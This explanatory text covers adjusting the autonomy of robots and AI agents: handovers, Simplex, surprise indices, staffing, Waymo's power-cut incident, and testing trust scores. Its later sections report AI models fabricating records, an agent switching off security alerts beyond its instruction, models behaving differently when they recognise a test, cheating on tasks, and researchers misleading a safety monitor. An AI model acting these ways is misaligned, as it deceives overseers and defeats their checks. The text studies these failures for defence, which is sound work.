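Sometimes more trials don't help, because the system lacks the information that separates safe cases from unsafe ones, like the robot that couldn't tell push doors from pull doors. Basich and colleagues treat seemingly random feedback as a clue that the supervisor is using a feature the robot ignores. Their method has four steps:

1. Find an action and situation that the robot has met at least 30 times but for which it still can't predict the supervisor's response.
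2. Look through the sensor data that the robot doesn't yet use for the feature most strongly correlated with those responses.
3. Retrain the model that predicts responses, using this feature and three quarters of the feedback.
4. Test the model on the remaining quarter, and keep the feature if predictions improve enough and no other situation becomes unpredictable.

Suppose the supervisor approves light doors and refuses heavy ones. Once the robot's model includes door size, the robot can predict the supervisor's responses and work more independently at light doors without taking more risks at heavy ones.

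Basich and colleagues tested this on their simulated campus. At first, the robot considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The supervisor also considered visibility, door size and whether a door needed a push or a pull, and gave a random response 5% of the time. To make the task harder, the researchers included misleading features, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building.

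When the deliveries varied, the robot found the missing features and learned to choose the best autonomy level in nearly 100% of situations. A robot that couldn't add features improved by only a few percentage points and kept asking for more feedback. When every delivery followed the same route, the robot found no missing feature for crosswalks, because it used only one crosswalk, where visibility never changed. A varied record therefore shows where a robot succeeds and also helps it learn which differences matter.

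The method depends on a supervisor who responds consistently and understands what the robot can do. It also needs the missing feature to be in the sensor data, so a robot whose sensors can't distinguish wet floors from dry ones can't learn to avoid water this way. Collecting enough examples of a rare situation can also take too long. One that occurs once in 400 deliveries would take 12,000 deliveries, or 600 days, to occur 30 times. The hospital would do better to close a corridor, wet the floor and run the trials itself.

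## Handing over when autonomy is reduced

Lowering a system's autonomy helps only if whatever takes over does better than the system would have alone. Shaikh's version of Chow's rule implies that a system should hand over less often when its fallback is worse.

A reduction takes different forms in different systems.

| Reduction | Driverless car | Delivery robot | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
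| Stop | Pulls over and parks | Parks against a wall | Ends the task and reports what it has done |
| Slow down | Drives at a lower speed | Moves at half speed | Makes fewer changes at a time |
| Simpler controller | Keeps its lane and brakes | Follows a fixed route and brakes for obstacles | A fixed script replaces the AI model |
| Ask for approval | Asks remote staff before crossing a junction | Asks a nurse before entering a corridor | Asks a person before each action |
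| Lose a permission | May not use motorways | May not use lifts | May read data but not write it |

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should gain autonomy only when engineers have assigned each safety signal a response and a named person to handle it. The invented hospital robot, for example, might stop and call the nurse in charge of the nearest ward when its familiarity reading is low.

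### Why stopping can be dangerous

No response, not even stopping, is safe in every situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that stopping can be unsafe when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something. It may be safer to complete a small part of the task first. If the hospital robot stops in a fire doorway, the door can't close, so the robot should move two metres further before parking.

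Software can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose an agent moves money between two accounts in two steps and loses write access after the first. The money has left one account, and the agent can neither deposit it in the other nor put it back. Engineers can group such steps into a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole, and restrict the agent's access only between transactions. If an attacker controls the agent, they may still prefer to cut access at once and repair the accounts later.

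### The Simplex architecture

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It lets an unproven controller run a machine for as long as a proven one could still rescue it. The proven controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and so is the switch between the two. Engineers first work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. The machine then repeats these steps many times a second:

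1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The switch calculates the worst state that the command could lead to before the next check.
3. If that state is in the recoverable set, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. The advanced controller regains control only when the machine is well inside the recoverable set, a form of hysteresis.

Suppose the hospital robot's simple controller only brakes, at 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot needs v² / (2 × 0.5) = v² metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so at 1 metre per second it needs 1 metre. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. The switch must therefore act when an obstacle is less than 1.1 metres away.

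This protection depends on the assumptions in the engineers' calculation, not on the trust score or how well the AI model understands the scene. If a wet floor cuts the braking to 0.2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and the 1.1-metre rule fails. The robot's sensors also have to register the water as an obstacle. An unfamiliar input can therefore cause failures in a verified fallback as well as in a trained model.

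### The time budget

A handover works only if

detection time + decision time + takeover time < time until harm

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 metre per second when water comes into view 6 metres ahead, so it will reach the water in 6 seconds. The novelty detector takes 1 second to collect three readings, and the software takes 0.2 seconds to decide. A nurse then needs 20 seconds to pick up a tablet, look at the camera image and take control. The total is 21.2 seconds, so the robot would reach the water about 15 seconds before she had control.

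With automatic braking, the robot travels 1.2 metres during detection and decision and 1 metre while braking, so it stops 3.8 metres short of the water. The nurse can then take the 20 seconds she needs, provided that the robot is not in anyone's way.

Around a blind corner, the robot might see the water from only 2 metres away. It needs 2.2 metres to stop, so it would drive into it. The hospital could make the robot slow to 0.8 metres per second before corners, which would cut its stopping distance to 1.6 metres. Detection and decision account for more than half of the stopping distance at either speed, so a faster detector would help as much as better brakes.

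Many software actions leave no time for a handover. An agent can delete a database table faster than a person can read the request, so approval has to come before the action.

### How a robot can trigger a handover

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes a robot that reports changes in its chances of success so that a supervisor can decide whether to take control.

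Before a task, the robot simulates it ten times, using a model of itself and of every known obstacle. From the results, it calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 that it will meet a target, such as reaching its goal within 60 seconds of driving. The supervisor sees this confidence as one of five labels, from "very bad" (below 0.25) to "very good" (0.75 or more). The simulations also predict the robot's position at each moment, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.

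Once a second during the task, the robot compares its actual position o with the prediction. It calculates a surprise index, the probability of a position at least as far from the mean:

SI = 2 · (1 − Φ(|o − μ| / σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The robot does this for all three coordinates and keeps the lowest value. If that value falls below a threshold δ, the robot runs new simulations, including any obstacles it has seen since, and reports its new confidence. For example, a robot that should be 10 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but has reached only 8 metres has a surprise index of 0.046. With δ = 0.05, that triggers a reassessment.

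The quick check took 0.003 seconds on average and the full reassessment took 46 seconds. The hospital robot would travel 46 metres in that time, so it would have to stop before reassessing itself. In the experiments, the robot stopped automatically when something blocked its path.

#### The measurements

The table shows the lowest surprise index, averaged over each run and then over 20 runs per condition. The real robot was a small wheeled vehicle that drove about 4 metres, over sandbags or towards a cardboard box.

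| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough ground that the robot's model included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The ground was equally rough in the first two conditions, so the index measured how unexpected the ground was rather than how difficult. The averages near 0.9 also suggest that the predicted spread was too wide. If it had matched the real spread, each coordinate's index would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest of the three would have averaged less. Predictions that are too wide cause few false alarms, but the robot has to stray further from them before it reacts.

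Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir also compared seven values of δ in simulation. Higher values made the robot reassess itself more often, which kept its reported confidence closer to what constant reassessment would have given (the correlation between δ and the error was −0.75) but took up more of its time (a correlation of 0.86). They found a value close to zero to be a good compromise.

The new confidence is only as accurate as the updated model. The real robot recognised obstacles by printed tags that the researchers had stuck on them. If a robot slipped on water that it could not recognise, its position would trigger a reassessment, but the new simulations would still use a dry floor and might return high confidence.

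#### The demonstration

In the 2024 study, Conlon played the supervisor in ten demonstration runs with the real robot, with δ set to 0.05. Each time, a box blocked the route, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and Conlon drove it around the box with a games controller. After he handed back control, the robot reassessed itself, reported "very good confidence" and finished the task. The runs show that the mechanism works from start to finish, but they do not test whether these reports improve decisions. The study recruited no participants, Conlon knew the system in detail, and there were no runs without reports for comparison, so Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir call for full studies with human subjects.

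### Whether operators use the reports well

An earlier online experiment did test ordinary operators. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people to guide a simulated robot across a partly hidden grid. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort the task, and they could switch driving modes at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself.

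Before some sets of tasks, the robot reported its confidence, and before others it reported nothing. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either reports based on 100 simulations or reports chosen at random. They also assigned each participant a robot that drove well or one that often moved at random. They recorded whether each task succeeded, failed or ended early, and asked participants how reliable and capable the robot seemed. To measure how participants divided the driving, they calculated

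control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

which runs from −1, when the person makes every move, to +1, when the robot does.

Teams failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with none. They also aborted more tasks when the robot gave reports, so some tasks that would have failed may have been abandoned instead. Participants put much more trust in a robot that drove well than in one that drove badly, but accurate reports raised their trust ratings only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

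Participants did more of the driving themselves after the robot's self-assessments were "bad" or "very bad" than after better ones. They tended to follow the self-assessments even when they were random. An operator who relies on a robot's self-assessment is therefore a poor check on it, especially for unfamiliar inputs, where the self-assessment is most likely to be wrong.

Some participants still let the robot drive after a poor report. Conlon and colleagues suggest studying whether people are biased towards automation, but the payment rules could also explain this choice. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made themselves, so they lost 3 points if they drove 30 squares by hand. By Chow's rule, letting the robot drive was the better choice if its chance of success was above 1 − 3/5, or 40%.

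### Operator skill and attention

A person can also make things worse by taking over. Robinson et al. (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, interviewed operators of search-and-rescue robots who had both worked with the robots and watched them work alone. One recalled an intervention that did more harm than good. Another planned to rely on the robots a bit more, but still thought they were less efficient without help. These are recollections from a few people, so they don't establish how often interventions do harm. In a documented case from normal service, a remote worker misinformed a Waymo car about a school bus's signals.

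High autonomy also leaves operators with little practice. At the hospital's 20 deliveries a day, the novelty detector raises 12 real alarms per 1,000 deliveries, or about one every four days. If ten nurses share the work, each handles a real alarm about once every six weeks, along with roughly four false ones. Nurses may start to dismiss alarms without looking, a problem called alarm fatigue.

Alarm fatigue lowers the share of unfamiliar deliveries that the detector and nurses catch together. The detector flags 80% of these deliveries. If nurses recognise only 60% of the real alarms, the same share that the reviewer caught in the seeded checks, the combined catch rate is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. A more sensitive detector could lower that rate further if its extra false alarms made the nurses less careful.

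### How staffing limits reductions

Suppose the hospital buys nine more robots, which brings the total to 200 deliveries and about 12 alarms a day. One person deals with all of them, at an average of 5 minutes each. That takes an hour of a ten-hour day, so the person is busy for a fraction ρ = 0.1 of the time. If alarms come at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for help:

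wait = h · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where h is the average handling time. The wait is about half a minute. If a stricter threshold raised the number of alarms to 108 a day, ρ would be 0.9 and the average wait would be 45 minutes. At 120 a day, the person would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing.

The hospital therefore has to consider how many staff it has when it chooses its thresholds. Waiting also adds to D, the cost of deferral in Chow's rule. If only the robot's delay matters, a stricter threshold may be justified at a quiet hour but not at a busy one.

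Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven US companies in 2026, argues that this assistance needs much stricter standards for fully driverless cars than for cars with a human backup at the wheel. Waymo's remote assistance agents advise its cars but do not drive them. About 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines.

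One agent can look after 43 cars only if few need help at the same time. The queueing formula assumes this too, because it treats requests as independent. If a burst pipe floods the corridor outside the pharmacy just as all ten hospital robots are leaving, all ten request help at once. The last robot waits 45 minutes for help to begin, although the average load that day is barely higher than usual.

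### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers while traffic built up behind them.

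Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable problems at first. Requests rose well above usual at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

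The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), however, reports that stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. It counts at least 63 retrievals, or 4% of the stops, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, probably confusing stops with cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, so the 96% does not show how much disruption those stops caused.

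Waymo's help line for emergency services failed under the same load. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Stanford CIS noted that some stopped cars also blocked others. Helping each car separately might therefore not clear a jam if the cars moved in the wrong order.

A shared cause can quickly use up the available help. Suppose all 70 agents are free, each answer takes one minute, and 500 cars request help at once. The last cars would wait about seven minutes. By then, the first cars would probably have reached another dark junction and requested help again.

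Each request for confirmation could be sensible by itself and still add to the jam. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two main changes. A surge in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, which could shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars there ask for help less often. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo product director says cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff about dark lights.

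The second change gives the cars more autonomy in an unusual situation, whereas a novelty detector would normally reduce it. This is reasonable if the cars handle dark junctions well and waiting has become the greater danger. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars handle these junctions well, because Waymo does not say how many crossings followed a remote agent's confirmation. Police officers also directed traffic at some junctions that day, so a car that crosses without requesting confirmation must recognise when an officer's signals override the four-way stop.

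The hospital could use a similar method. When the first robot stops at the flood, a nurse marks the corridor as closed on the map all ten robots share, and the other nine take another route. The nurse handles one request instead of ten, though a wrong answer would affect all ten robots.

Marking a power cut does not help with other emergencies. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman says regulators should require proof that driverless cars can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Remote staff would have been of little use in July 2026, when Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In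 San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

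## Testing the score and protecting it from manipulation

Trust score software can fail like any other, so engineers should test it before it controls a robot or an AI agent. The test has to show that the autonomy level falls when the system can no longer do the work and otherwise stays the same.

### The test procedure

#### Replay the log

The test that needs the fewest resources runs logged tasks through the score in their original order. Engineers compare the autonomy level the score would have set for each task with the task's outcome. The score must use only information from before the task, because otherwise it would already include the outcome it is being tested against.

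Replaying logged tasks is a reliable test only if the log labels them correctly. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined tasks that AI agents had officially passed. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader confirmed the pass, whether the agent had actually worked out the answer, whether its final report was true, and whether five repeat runs gave a consistent result. Only 19 of 84 passes on one benchmark met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes met them, and inconsistent results were the main problem. The criteria are strict, since a pass also failed them if nobody could rerun its grader. Even so, the hospital should check a sample of its logged successes by hand before it replays them.

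#### Hold out whole kinds of situation

Testing a trust score on a random part of the data, as engineers often do, is too easy a test because the test cases resemble those left in the record. If the invented hospital sets aside 40 of its robot's 400 deliveries at random, about 4 will involve a lift, and the other 36 or so lift trips will stay in the record. The score predicts about 98% success, and the 40 test trips will probably match that.

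Suppose the hospital sets aside all 40 lift trips instead. The remaining record has a lower bound of 98.3%, but the robot succeeded on only 85% of the lift trips. This test is much closer to what happens when a robot meets something new.

The held-out trips must also be kept out of the novelty detector's reference data and any data used to set weights and thresholds. Hodge and colleagues warn that a detector can do well on the kinds of unfamiliar input that engineers had when they built it but badly on others. They also want independent testers to verify a model before deployment, using data that was not in its training set.

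#### Inject faults

Logs contain few faults, so engineers have to add some, such as blurred images or a dragging wheel. Each fault needs a sudden and a gradual version, because a rule that reacts at once to a sharp drop may ignore a slow decline, as TRAP did. Shihab and colleagues kept the random values in each simulated run the same and changed only how quickly the fault developed, so nothing else could explain the difference in results. They had to slow down every signal, because a sudden rise in risk alone would have lowered the score by about 0.1, roughly enough to trigger TRAP.

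Each fault also needs a matching case without one, to reveal needless reductions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) did this for software that decides whether a coding agent may change a file. The test contained 87 changes that the software should have blocked or sent to a person, and 87 harmless ones of similar kinds. An earlier version had 280 cases, but most were near-copies, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set with a different mechanism in each case.

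A test may also find no problem because it never produced the condition it was meant to detect. When Shihab and colleagues first looked for agents with different levels under identical conditions, they found none, because their generator never created the necessary histories.

#### Run the score in the background

Next, the score runs on live inputs and logs the levels it would have set, while staff supervise the robot as before. In 20 days the hospital robot makes 400 deliveries, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of that rate. Only 1.5% of deliveries involve unfamiliar inputs, so collecting 30 would take 100 days, and the hospital still needs the held-out situations and injected faults. The hospital also can't learn from this run whether staff would start to ignore the alarms, because staff don't receive any.

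#### Audit the score in service

Once the score controls the robot, staff should check a random sample of trips, because checking only trips with low scores would never find failures at high scores. If staff audit 2 of the 20 deliveries each day and find no failures in 30 days, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 5%, the highest rate the hospital accepts without approval. Seeded checks can show whether the auditors are paying attention.

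### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Failures at high autonomy | Failed tasks the system did alone ÷ all tasks it did alone |
| Missed unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs that did not lower the level ÷ all unfamiliar inputs |
| Needless reductions | Reductions on tasks the system would have completed alone ÷ all tasks it would have completed alone |
| Delay before reduction | Time from the start of a fault to the first reduction |
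| Share of autonomous work | Tasks the system did alone ÷ all tasks |

A useless system can score perfectly on any one of these measures. For example, a robot can avoid all failures at high autonomy by never working alone, or all needless reductions in autonomy by always working alone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring safety and usefulness together, though it reports no measurements.

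Shihab and colleagues also report stability, the share of intervals in which the level didn't change. The policy that never reacts scores a perfect 1.0. Average delay has a similar flaw, because it leaves out the runs in which the level never fell. Engineers should report the number of those runs next to the average.

Suppose the hospital replays its 400 deliveries and stages 10 more over wet floors, with someone ready to stop the robot. The hospital holds out the lift trips and the wet-floor trips for testing.

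| Situation | Trips | Robot works alone | Fails while alone | Needless reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lift, dry floor | 360 | 342 | 2 | 18 |
| Lift (held out) | 40 | 30 | 5 | 9 |
| Wet floor (held out) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 410 | 378 | 11 | 28 |

In the bottom row, the robot works alone on 92% of trips and succeeds on 97.1% of those, with a lower bound of 95.2%, which still meets the hospital's 95% requirement. But in the held-out situations, 9 of the 36 trips it makes alone fail. The detector misses 36 of these 50 unfamiliar trips, or 72%, whereas the hospital had assumed 20%.

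The total hides this because nine tenths of the robot's solo trips are ordinary. Adding more ordinary trips would improve the total without making the robot better at handling lifts or water. The hospital should therefore set a separate requirement for each held-out situation.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if it tests a score using the score's own inputs. Suppose the hospital checks how often its robot worked alone while its score was below 0.95. It will find no cases, because the software prevents them, and it would find none even if a broken camera made every input wrong. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of excess authority has a similar weakness.

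Tests can also be circular because of who writes them. Zabolotnii's software at first let through 7 of the 87 changes it should have stopped. After a fix it let through none, but only on the same cases that had exposed the gaps. An AI model from another company, given only the policy and a public description of the checks, then wrote 124 new cases. The software let through 35 of the 79 it should have stopped. Some of those involved faults in the test setup or problems the checks were never meant to catch. Without them, the figure was 16 of 62, or 26%.

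Zabolotnii tested a strict rule, which requires every check to pass, against a weighted score built from the same checks. With the best settings, chosen in hindsight, the score let through the same cases as the rule. With a software vendor's published example settings, it let through 78 of the 79 cases. The settings matter, but no way of combining the checks can make up for a missing one.

Tests that rely on AI models have a related weakness. In tests of *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising AI agents, one Gemini 2.5 model generated the simulated logs and another judged the results. The judge wasn't given the right answers, and MI9 itself follows fixed rules, but two closely related models may miss the same problems. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) separates its evidence into facts that software can verify, labels for when an agent should have asked a person,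 and an AI judge's ratings. The labels come from templates written for the study, and the paper says real use would need labels from experts.

The remedy is to test the score against independent outcomes, which don't come from the system, its score or the people who built them. The hospital could compare the robot's log with the pharmacy's receipts and the laboratory's notes on spoiled samples. The log lists the blood sample left on a warm shelf as a success, but the laboratory's notes might show that it spoiled. Such outcomes often arrive late, and staff have to spend time matching them to trips.

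Zabolotnii proposes a stricter design for a field study. Two qualified reviewers label real tasks before anyone adds faults, and the researchers then run each task with and without one added fault. They compare the results with those of another system that has the same detectors, and count harmful actions, wrongful refusals and delays.

Outsiders can also examine the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

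### Manipulating the score

Once a score controls permissions, some people gain from raising it without making the system more reliable. A supplier may want its robot to qualify sooner, and an attacker may want the access that a high score brings.

#### Padded records

Suppose the robot's supplier adds 600 night trips along an empty corridor, all successful. The record is now 992 successes in 1,000 trips, and the lower bound rises from 0.964 to 0.986, even though the robot still fails on 15% of its lift trips.

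Keeping a separate record for each kind of task prevents this, if hospital staff decide which kind each task belongs to. The hospital could also count only trips that its own staff requested. These measures would slow promotion even for systems that do not manipulate the score. A robot that makes two lift trips a day would need at least 29 days to complete the 58 clean trips that give a lower bound of 0.95.

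#### Good behaviour followed by abuse

Researchers have long studied this problem in reputation systems, such as seller ratings in online marketplaces. A seller can earn good ratings on cheap goods and then cheat the buyers of expensive ones. No formula based on past sales can prevent this, because until the first fraud the seller's record is the same as an honest seller's.

A limit on stakes works better than the threat of losing a good score, because an attacker who has taken over someone else's agent has no reason to protect its reputation. If an AI agent needs approval to spend more than $100 a day, it can lose at most $100 a day on its own, however high its score. But a person has to keep approving larger payments, even for an agent that has never done anything wrong.

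A system with a bad record might also start again under a new name. Under *AgentCap*, where the default starting score is 0.8, any agent whose score had fallen below that would benefit from doing so. Starting every newcomer at the lowest level, as AWS does, removes this benefit but also holds back honest newcomers.

#### Tampering with the logs

A false log produces a false trust score, and evidence can disappear even without an attacker. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In another case, an agent at OpenAI switched off security alerts because it treated a user's request to stop sending Slack messages as covering the alerts too.

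The main defence is to keep the log where the system can't change it. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing that entry later creates a mismatch. Zabolotnii's proposed record also identifies the versions of the rules and software in use, and a missing entry counts as a failure in itself.

These measures have drawbacks. Detailed logs may expose patients' data, and a robot that loses its network connection could lose autonomy even though it is working properly. A hash also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

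#### Inputs made to look familiar

No novelty detector catches everything, and an attacker may look for the inputs it misses. Comparing independent sources makes such inputs harder to find. The hospital robot, for example, could check its camera against a moisture sensor. It could also keep to a speed limit however familiar the corridor looks. But a second sensor costs money and adds false stops, and the speed limit slows every trip.

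Monitors that read an AI agent's text have the same weakness. Zabolotnii cites a test of a monitor that rated the danger of each action out of 10. If the rating was 3 or higher, the action was halted until a person decided whether to allow it. When researchers deliberately misled the monitor, its average rating of a harmful action dropped by more than half, to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating was too low to halt the action. The monitor had based its rating on text that the researchers could influence. Restricting it to evidence that the agent can't write would help, but it would lose the agent's explanations, which are sometimes useful.

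### AI agents that recognise a test

An AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently, in which case its record describes only its behaviour in tests. This problem doesn't arise when a robot's wheels slip on water, because they slip whether or not the robot is being tested.

By 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had worked with OpenAI and found that models misbehaved less when their written reasoning showed that they recognised a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says that behaviour changed clearly after researchers removed the visible signs of that recognition. He also discusses an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested (Fortune, 2025). When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to suspicions that a situation was fake, the model's behaviour moved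 towards that of its predecessor.

Newer models recognise tests more often, according to the system cards that developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic found internal evidence in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of test recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

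An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters for a trust score only if it changes how well the agent behaves. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's 43% figure does not show how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changed or in which direction. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's newest model, thezvi finds evidence in both directions.

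In an outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious way to cheat. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A record of only the labelled runs would therefore show Fable 5.2 as honest 93% of the time, compared with 66% without the label. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

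OpenAI found the opposite effect in a larger comparison. According to Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared whether six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their output mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The models' success seemed to depend heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately match the real ones, but the result is good reason not to assume that models always look better under observation. Engineers therefore can't correct a record by subtracting a fixed amount for test recognition.

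More realistic tests help only for a while. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if its tool responses are inconsistent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that search for failures.

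The best evidence for a trust score comes from ordinary work that people audit afterwards. Supervised work is weaker evidence because an agent that knows a person will approve each action may behave differently once it works alone. After promoting an agent to a higher level of autonomy, engineers should therefore start a separate record for that level and compare it with the old one. Failures in ordinary work have real consequences, so the agent should begin with tasks that people can undo. Success on those tasks doesn't establish how it would behave when the stakes are higher, so the hospital or company using it would still need to limit what it can do alone.
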